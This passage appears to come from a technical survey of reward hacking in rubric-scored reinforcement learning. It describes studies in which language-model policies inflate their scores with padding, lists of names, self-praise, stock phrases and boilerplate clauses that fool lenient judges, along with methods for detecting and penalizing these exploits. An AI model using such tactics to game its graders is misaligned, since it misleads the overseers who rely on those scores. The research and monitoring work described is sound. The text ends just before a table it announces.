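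*EvoRubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer jointly with the policy. It scored 2.88 points higher on HealthBench than a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria, as in DR Tulu, and 0.83 points higher on another medical benchmark. Both benchmarks measure answer quality, so the scores don't show which rubric writer catches exploits better.

*AMARIS* (2026) deals with exploits that return. Its rubric writer receives a report on the latest answers, along with relevant records from earlier in training. If the report shows reward hacking, the writer is instructed to reword the exploited criterion, add a penalty and check whether the same hack has appeared before. If it has, the writer must apply a stronger penalty than last time.

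Such a record would keep the information that DR Tulu loses when it drops an item. Raising the penalty each time an exploit returns is riskier, because it can return for different reasons. If the old penalty was too small, a larger one should help. But if the policy has learned a version of the exploit that the judge doesn't detect, a larger penalty won't apply to it and will fall mostly on honest answers that the judge flags by mistake. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, heavy penalties combined with false alarms led some policies to stop attempting the problems.

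## Padding, name-dropping and unsupported claims: two studies of what penalties can fix

Padding, lists of technical terms and unsupported claims can appear in answers to almost any question, so a rubric writer who works on one prompt at a time has to guard against them in every rubric. Two studies of medical rubrics disagree about why these faults spread during training. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics leave out, which suggests adding penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to how points are added up, which lets a policy offset a penalty by earning points elsewhere.

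### More complete answers that lost the comparison

In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. The judges without the rubric also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
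|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The 78.4% depends partly on the rubric-free judges, whose instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions to compare several trained models with an untrained one, then repeated the comparison with different instructions. One trained model won 14.3% of the time under the first set and 65.2% under the second. A rubric-free judge is therefore not a neutral measure of quality, and its exact win rate is less reliable than the pattern in the ratings.

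Other measurements fit that pattern. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). So the policy apparently made more errors mainly because it said more, and a penalty for each error would partly penalize length.

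### Why rubrics list more things to include than to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts to see what the rubrics rewarded. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria that require a specific statement made up almost half of the weight, while those that require the judge to check whether the answer is true made up 3.6%.

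The changes during training matched the weights. The policy met 27.6% of the presence-based criteria before training and 42.5% after it, while its rate on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They are about the easiest thing to add, since one stock sentence can serve for thousands of prompts.

The imbalance comes from how people and models write rubrics. These rubrics came from a dataset that *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built in three stages. A model first writes criteria with a reference answer in view. The pipeline then merges criteria proposed by several models, and finally compares two excellent answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. Each stage works from good answers. Every fact in them can become a criterion, but they don't show the faults of a policy that hasn't been trained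 yet. A good answer also needs only a fairly short list of facts, while an answer can be misleading, irrelevant or overconfident in countless ways.

Experts who write penalties face the same difficulty. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts could give a criterion any weight from −10 to 10. One negative criterion is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that provision of US tax law is irrelevant. The judge can check this item easily, but it doesn't penalize a policy for bringing in other irrelevant provisions. A general item against irrelevant law would cover every case, but the judge would have to decide what is relevant. *ARES* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, requires both positive and negative criteria for every question. This guarantees some penalties, but they may not match what the policy later does.

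All this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues trained no policy with extra penalties, ran each configuration only once, and list "adding targeted negative criteria" among the next steps. Their comparison with HealthBench also gives weaker support than it appears to. On prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to absence-based criteria, conciseness fell by only 1.38 points and overall quality by 0.24. But HealthBench's better balance can't explain these smaller declines, because the policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases and the judges that measured the declines used no rubric.

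### How easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same medical rubrics and attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters make up the points on easier criteria. A reminder to drink enough water may earn as much as a correct judgement about whether the patient needs an ambulance. Training favours the reminder because it is easy to produce, while the judgement takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong.

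The study trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the same kind of criteria that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians (0.62 on a balanced F1 score) was close to the agreement among physicians (0.65).

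With summed criteria, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One test question reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, which were to give an urgent referral that isn't buried in text, and to either ask for the missing details or advise on each likely situation.

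In a repeat of the experiment, with the model saved every 50 steps, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

### Groups of criteria and failure clauses

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies or planning tests. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each verdict is 1 if the answer complies with the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, where complying with a penalty item means avoiding the fault. The credit $g$ for a group is the product of its verdicts, so a single 0 cancels it. The group's weight $W$ is the total weight of its criteria, ignoring signs. With $K$ groups, the score is:

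$$R = \frac{W_1 g_1 + W_2 g_2 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K}$$

One published example concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and the group for recognising an emergency has a weight of 59. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion in that group with a weight of 10 always adds 10/233, or about 4% of the score. In ProRubric, the amount it adds depends on whether the answer also meets the group's other criteria. If the answer meets all of them 10% of the time, this criterion adds 2.5% on average, and if it meets them 90% of the time, it adds 23%. The policy therefore gains much more from completing a group than from meeting isolated easy criteria.

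Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence that names conditions under which the group earns no credit, whatever else the answer contains. The clause works like a veto on one group instead of the whole score, so more text can still earn credit in the other groups.

In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in its failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on the paragraph, with no multiplication. This makes every group a compound criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often mark such criteria as met when an answer meets only part of them.

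The published failure clauses also show how hard it is to write down what an answer should avoid. In the car-accident example, the patient's answer fails if it leaves out the advice to seek urgent care, the advice not to eat or drink, the likely tests or a closing summary of the safety message. A few conditions describe active faults, such as stating a definite diagnosis, but most require the answer to include something, and none mentions padding.

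### Testing the incentive before training

A developer can check what a rubric rewards without training a policy on it. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and scored them again. The table gives the average change in score, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means ProRubric's groups with the original wording and no failure clauses.

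| Edit | Summed criteria | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, an answer gained about eight times as much from naming an item as it lost from dropping the key advice, so it could do both and still raise its score. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming. Only the full version imposed a large penalty for the needless test, which the paper attributes to the failure clauses.

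Dropping the key advice lowered scores surprisingly little, even under ProRubric. This is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group of criteria that contained the advice, so dropping it could not lower their score for that group any further. All-or-nothing credit penalizes missing an important criterion only once the policy can meet the rest of its group.

Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the summed score by 22.7 points, three times the gain from naming an item. In a later test on 35 medical cases, a longer addition raised the summed score by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. ProRubric therefore discourages empty name-dropping but still rewards real elaboration, even more than the summed score does, whether or not the patient wants it.

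### What changed after training

All figures in the next table are for the 4B model. Except for the untrained model, each is an average over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
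| Summed, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

The grouping and overall-grade rows are the clearest evidence against summing points across criteria, because both kept every criterion word for word. Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and a single overall grade recovered 10.7. ProRubric did no better than the overall grade, even though it rewrote the criteria and added failure clauses. Giving each ProRubric group partial credit made almost no difference, at 36.3. Preventing any criterion from earning points on its own seems to help, and strict all-or-nothing credit adds little beyond that.

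Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show the effect of returning to the original length. In another comparison, the policies had to answer within 2,048 tokens, and a judge given no rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs it could decide. The limit didn't make the answers equally long, so length could still account for part of that preference.

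All the runs with a rubric judge also had a length penalty. The penalty began at 4,096 tokens and took off up to half a point from a maximum score of 1. The average answer under the summed reward was about 2,900 tokens long, assuming roughly four characters per token, so most padded answers were too short to trigger the penalty.

Removing only the failure clauses had a small effect. Appropriateness fell by 2.3 points, with drops of between 0.9 and 4.0 in the three runs. The clauses may matter more than this, because the removal only deleted sentences with certain explicit phrases. However, a third judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the grouped version with the original wording slightly above ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3), and both above the summed criteria (14.4). The evidence for grouping is therefore consistent across judges and much stronger than the evidence for failure clauses.

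Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. When judges compared whole medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. On ResearchQA, where answers are partly meant to be broad, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the summed criteria scored 62.9.

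### Missing penalties or additive scoring

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its result as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who attributed the decline to missing penalties, but its own experiments support both explanations. In one experiment, the team added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the resulting appropriateness.

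| Scoring | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Under additive scoring, the extra criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did, with no loss of coverage. Combining the criterion with ProRubric worked better than either did alone. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so part of the gain comes from training for what is tested. Still, a missing criterion was part of the problem, and the new one worked even with additive scoring.

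Its weight probably helped. It equalled the average weight of a ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the total, while an ordinary item in a medical rubric of about 30 criteria accounts for roughly 3%.

The reweighted rubric in the earlier table is weak evidence that penalties fail, because only 2.6% of its criteria had negative weights. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate ones, and gave negative weight to criteria about needless tests, and appropriateness stayed at 25.3. The science rubrics are better evidence. They included negative weights from the start, and training on them with a sum still lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a separate four-part measure. In medicine, the same measure fell by 28.9 points.

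Ryu and colleagues ran the experiment that Mahmoud's team had left for later, using the same medical dataset and starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added two general criteria to every rubric. One requires every part of the answer to be necessary, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". The other requires every claim to be correct and supported. In a separate run, they raised the weights of the rubrics' existing absence-based criteria. They also tested a reward called FORK, which is based on whether each sentence is necessary and correct. Precision in the table is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, as judged by GPT-5.4.

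| Reward used in training | Win rate against the untrained model | Coverage | Precision | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed criteria | 3.1% | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 |
| Plus two general criteria | 4.3% | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 |
| Both questions asked of each sentence | 44.0% | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 |

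The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare. Both rewards depend on whether the content is necessary and correct. Having the judge assess the whole text at once hardly changed the policy, while having it assess each sentence halved the length of the answers and raised the win rate tenfold.

A yes-or-no item about padding gives the policy no reason to stop at one superfluous sentence, because the thirtieth costs no more than the first. A share of sentences falls with every addition. FORK combines that share, $P$, with coverage, $C$, in a harmonic mean:

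$$F = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and covers 60% of the rubric. It scores 0.69. If adding ten filler sentences raises coverage to 70%, precision drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the score drops to 0.51.

The harmonic mean is not essential for suppressing padding. Ryu and colleagues also used a plain average of precision and coverage, which is additive scoring, and reached a precision of 55.3, slightly above FORK's, though coverage fell to 26.2. Additive scoring can therefore suppress padding if the penalty grows with the amount of padding and carries enough weight. This suggests that summing scores is not the whole problem, although the failure of the two general criteria suggests that simply adding penalties is not enough to fix it.

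*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also supports changing the scoring. They mark which criteria depend on which others, and reduce the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on probably fails. For example, an answer shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average score over three benchmarks from 66.4 under a plain sum to 72.6. A strict version that cancelled the credit completely scored 64.0, below the plain sum. Judges make mistakes, and a strict rule passes a mistake about one criterion on to all those that depend on it. Developers who try failure clauses should keep them for faults that the judge can recognise reliably.

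### Sample penalty items for three exploits

The following items are invented. Each describes a fault, so the judge answers "yes" when the fault is present and the score goes down.

- **Padding:** "The answer contains sentences that the user could lose without missing anything they asked for or need for their safety."
- **Keyword lists:** "The answer names a condition, drug, test or technical term without explaining how it bears on this user's situation."
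- **Unsupported assertions:** "The answer states as fact something that the supplied sources or established knowledge do not support, or states it more strongly than they do."

For the padding item, the judge has to decide whether removing each sentence would leave the user worse off. The five candidate judges that Ryu and colleagues tested did this poorly, and their verdicts on necessity had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.58 with those of three stronger models. The judge for the criterion added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was also unreliable. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and a second judge found about half of those verdicts unwarranted. The criterion discouraged extra material without protecting the most important advice, since adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

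A policy could satisfy the padding item's wording by putting filler in sentences that also say something necessary, so that no whole sentence can be removed. It could also tie generic advice to the user with a phrase such as "because you take warfarin". To make padding easier to judge, FORK gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address the criterion, so repetition earns less. In a check on 40 answers, deleting the 40% of sentences with the least credit hardly lowered coverage. However, this approach treats a useful sentence as padding if the rubric's writer didn't think of the point it makes.

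The keyword item requires the judge to find the explanation for each term and check that it concerns this user. A policy can get past a lenient judge by attaching a stock clause to every name, such as "which may be relevant in your case". In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) measured how lenient judges can be. From 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, they deleted the content it required and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

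It may be better to stop giving points for names. In the science rubrics, many criteria require a derivation, and naming an item left the score unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. In the medical rubrics it left the score unchanged in only 37. A bare list earns no points under a criterion such as "explains why ibuprofen is riskier for someone on warfarin", so no penalty is needed to offset them. *ARES* likewise tells its rubric writer to describe the idea the judge should look for instead of a particular string of words. If a question has a checkable answer, rubric credit can also depend on getting it right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives rubric credit only to responses whose final answer is correct. When it also gave credit to wrong answers, the policy drifted towards listing plausible names from the documents, and the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1.

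The item on unsupported assertions is easiest to apply when the judge has the source. Fan and Yoon trained models on questions about the abstracts of medical papers, with penalties for unsupported claims, for contradicting or overstating the abstract, and for a missing or generic explanation. In one example, their system rewrote the overstatement penalty to name the specific unsupported claims and raised it from 6 points to 8. They also capped the whole rubric score at a rating of how well the sources support the answer's claims, so points from other criteria can't make up for unsupported claims. Removing the cap together with the evidence checks on individual criteria lowered results on two benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points, in single training runs. Without a source, the judge must rely on its own knowledge and may miss the errors the policy makes.

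A policy can satisfy such an item superficially in several ways. It can add "may" to every claim, the opposite of the overconfidence that Moonshot feared in Kimi K2. It can copy the source, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copied and empty sentences as an exploit of faithfulness checks. It can also say less, as in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where models penalized for errors learned to give brief or uninformative answers.

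Policies can also fill an answer with true statements that don't address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers from each method that produced them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original. When the reward also covered relevance, the share still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate reached 54.4%. A penalty for unsupported claims therefore works best alongside a check that the supported claims answer the question.

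## Noticing a new exploit in time: the CHERRL experiments and two warning measures

Penalties for padding or name-dropping target faults that people had already seen in trained policies. With a new exploit, much depends on how soon someone notices it. But in an ordinary training run, nobody knows when an exploit began, so they can't tell how late they noticed it. Wang and colleagues built a test environment where the start of an exploit is known, called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

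### Planting a bias in the judge

In CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks only whether the answer contains a planted feature. The policy trains on the sum:

$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + \alpha b$$

The first judge gives the clean score. The term $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without getting better at the task.

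The CHERRL experiments tested four planted biases: for particular words (lexical), blessings and friendly closing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself (self-praise) and a three-part layout (format). Each bias was tested on both medical questions and instruction following, with one bias per run. The policy was Qwen3-4B.

The onset of an exploit is the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature pass their thresholds. Wang and colleagues try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the step that comes up most often. The lowest threshold for the average bonus is 0.08, so about 16% of all answers already earn the bonus by the official onset, and even an alarm at exactly that step would come after the exploit had begun to spread.

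### Discoverability and exploitability

Discoverability is how soon the policy finds a bias, and the onset measures it. Exploitability is how quickly the exploit spreads after that.

| Planted bias | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Lexical ("feel free" closings) | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Lexical ("empower" and similar) | Instruction following | 116 | 1.09 |
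| Format | Instruction following | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the tone bias in instruction following or the format bias in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that answers with the rewarded tone or format are too rare in those tasks for the policy to find the bonus before training ended.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in answers that did well on the task and in answers that did badly. When the ratio is above 1, the feature tends to appear in good answers, so ordinary training reinforces it too. Wang and colleagues conclude that a bias is easier to discover when it is associated with good answers. The table broadly fits this conclusion, but their other runs fit it less well. With the bonus lowered to 0.3, the medical lexical bias had a lower odds ratio than the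 format bias (0.79 against 0.88), yet its onset came earlier, at step 133 rather than step 316. Something else must matter too, and an obvious candidate is how often the policy initially writes the feature.

Once an exploit had started, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which was harder for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked directly for the three-part layout, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features. The format exploit took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

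A larger bonus did make the onset earlier. In the medical lexical run, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1. A deduction that cancels only part of an exploit's gain should act like a smaller bonus, so it would probably give the developer more time but not stop the exploit.

Self-praise, which Ant Group's team found by reading high-scoring answers, took the longest to appear, so a developer who checked for exploits only in the first few hundred steps would have missed it. It also did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The runs with the tone and lexical biases ended at 43.2 and 44.4.

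### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to name the first exploit before training began. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference solution, and some of them accepted empty answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

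$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of answers in which the policy writes the pattern, and $f$ is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose the policy writes one pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. That pattern earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 1% of answers earns about two, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

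In the main experiment, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs, so an audit of the judge alone would have identified the wrong pattern half the time. A rubric writer can do better by also counting how often the current policy writes each suspicious pattern.

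Lyu and colleagues then used a rule to block one pattern in each of four runs. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, which changed nothing because the policy was already moving toward a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another pattern, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

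The experiment had to be somewhat artificial because the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote these patterns by itself. The researchers fine-tuned it to write them. All the exploitation also happened on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so gets a large advantage.

An exploit's rarity before training gives little protection on its own. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using one word. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.8% of stories before training, reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories by step 100.

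In another of these experiments, an added criterion made the exploit worse. The hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver", and the researchers added a visible criterion against any word containing the letter "v". This should have discouraged "silver", but it also ruled out many ordinary words, so the visible score became hard to raise. The hidden bonus was then the easiest way left to improve, and the model learned to earn it. A criterion written against an exploit can therefore backfire if honest answers often fail it too.

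If a developer can already detect an exploit, data from earlier runs can help forecast when it will begin. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) used data from a few smaller runs to simulate training on programming tasks, and predicted the exploit's median onset under new training settings to within 11.3%.

### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test an AI agent that searches training logs for exploits. The agent sees the step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus, which a developer wouldn't have in a real run. It can read answers from any step, count words and phrases, run its own analysis programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. When it succeeded, it compared early answers with late ones, picked out a suspicious change, measured how common the change was at several steps and narrowed down when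 it began.

The table gives the results for the better of two versions, which ran on Qwen3.5-plus.

| Run | Reference onset | Agent's date | Agent's name for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 75 | Padding with meta-commentary |
| Medical, lexical | 91 | 86 | Length inflation |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 | 132 | Verbosity and "empower" spam |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | Format template |
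| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Self-praise |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | Meta-commentary |

The agent's estimates of when the exploits began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the exploit grew so gradually that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets ranging from step 301 to step 443. A general-purpose coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed three of the six exploits. An exploit such as adding a friendly closing phrase is hard to recognize without comparing the answer with earlier ones that lacked the phrase.

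The agent worked retrospectively, with access to late answers in which the exploit was obvious, so these errors don't show how long it would take to raise an alarm during training. Wang and colleagues didn't measure that delay. The agent's false alarm rate is also unknown, because all six test runs contained an exploit and the two CHERRL runs without one were left out of the test.

The agent can also fail by checking too few points in the run. With a tight limit on tool calls, it dated several exploits to near the end of the run. In a development trial with a different model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the "empower" exploit to step 631, more than 500 steps too late.

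For a rubric writer, misnaming an exploit matters more than misdating it. The agent labeled the "feel free" closings as length inflation, and a criterion against long answers would have missed them. The second version dated the medical self-praise to within one step but labeled it a format template. The evidence attached to an alert is a better guide than its label, and in the "feel free" run that evidence included the phrase.

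An exploit can also appear in behavior that earns no reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different way of searching logs, using features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal activity. The search found duplicate messages in a run where every message earned a small reward. Looking more closely, the researchers found that the policy had also begun to duplicate its diary entries, which earned no reward. A criterion that covered only messages would not have penalized the duplicate diary entries.

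The log-reading agent costs under five cents per run. However, the planted exploits were fairly easy to spot, since each left a repeated phrase or layout in the text. An answer that discusses the right topic without making the required point leaves no such trace, so someone has to check the judge's verdicts to find it.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues check the training judge's verdicts with their reference panel, which consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their exploitation rate, measured every 25 training steps, is the share by weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

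$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all the criteria of 300 test prompts.

The warfarin rubric, without its penalty item, can serve as an example. At one checkpoint, the training judge credits the bleeding warning (4 points) and the safer painkiller (2 points). At the next, it also credits the patient's own risk factors (3 points) and follow-up (1 point), which adds 4 points. If all three reference judges find that the answer only lists general risk factors, they reject 3 of those 4 points, and the exploitation rate is 75%. If even one reference judge accepts the risk factors, the rate is 0. Requiring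 all three judges to reject a credit is meant to keep the measure from overstating the problem.

This measure rose from 39% to 65% in medicine under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and stayed at 15–21% under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. It was higher in science, where it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed at 19–28% under the strong one. The pattern held for larger policies. When the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical rate under the weak judge still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

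Testing the judge before training does little to predict this. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of the criteria on the starting model's medical answers. The exploitation rate is much higher because it counts only the criteria that the policy has just learned to get credit for.

The rate can rise because the judge makes more errors or because the policy makes fewer real improvements. If the judge wrongly grants 39 of 100 new credits of equal weight, the rate is 39%. If real improvements later run out and the judge wrongly grants 39 of 60, the rate is 65%, although the number of errors hasn't changed. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of errors did grow during training, but a developer should track both the rate and the number of errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as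 met and a stronger judge rejects. It includes credits from earlier in training, so it shows how much error has built up.

The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of medical answers that experts had graded, its unanimous verdicts agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did (F1 scores of 80.5 and 80.2), and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15–21% under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's errors.

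The exploitation rate is expensive to measure because three frontier models have to grade every test answer at every checkpoint. But it shows the rubric writer exactly which criteria are failing. Each credit the panel rejects belongs to one criterion and comes with the training judge's reason for granting it and the panel's reasons for refusing it.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers with and without the rubric. If $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, $x$ the user's prompt and $C$ the rubric, the self-internalization gap is

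$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns. The mean covers ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The gap is normally negative, since the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric they were written for. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric, the gap closes towards zero.

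In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training score under the weak judge kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no such warning.

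A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criterion has failed or what the policy is doing wrong. A peak is also visible only after the gap has started to widen, so the developer needs saved copies of the policy to go back to. Stopping in time can bring only a modest gain. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell only to 0.360 by step 450.

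The gap also does not capture anything the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy's answers with answers written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued, even though the rubric-free judges had come to prefer the untrained model's answers.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* use a model's own probabilities to look for particular exploits. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, then measure how likely the model is to produce those words itself and how often an exploit follows. Early in training, the resulting estimates of the exploit rate were 100 to 100,000 times too low, but their trend still separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. The test used fine-tuning, and most of the comparison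 was between a model trained on exploits and models trained on other data, so it was much easier than forecasting exploits in a real reinforcement learning run.

### Errors that a new penalty won't fix

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected and used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training judge went wrong in each case. The warfarin examples and the remedies in this table are illustrations.

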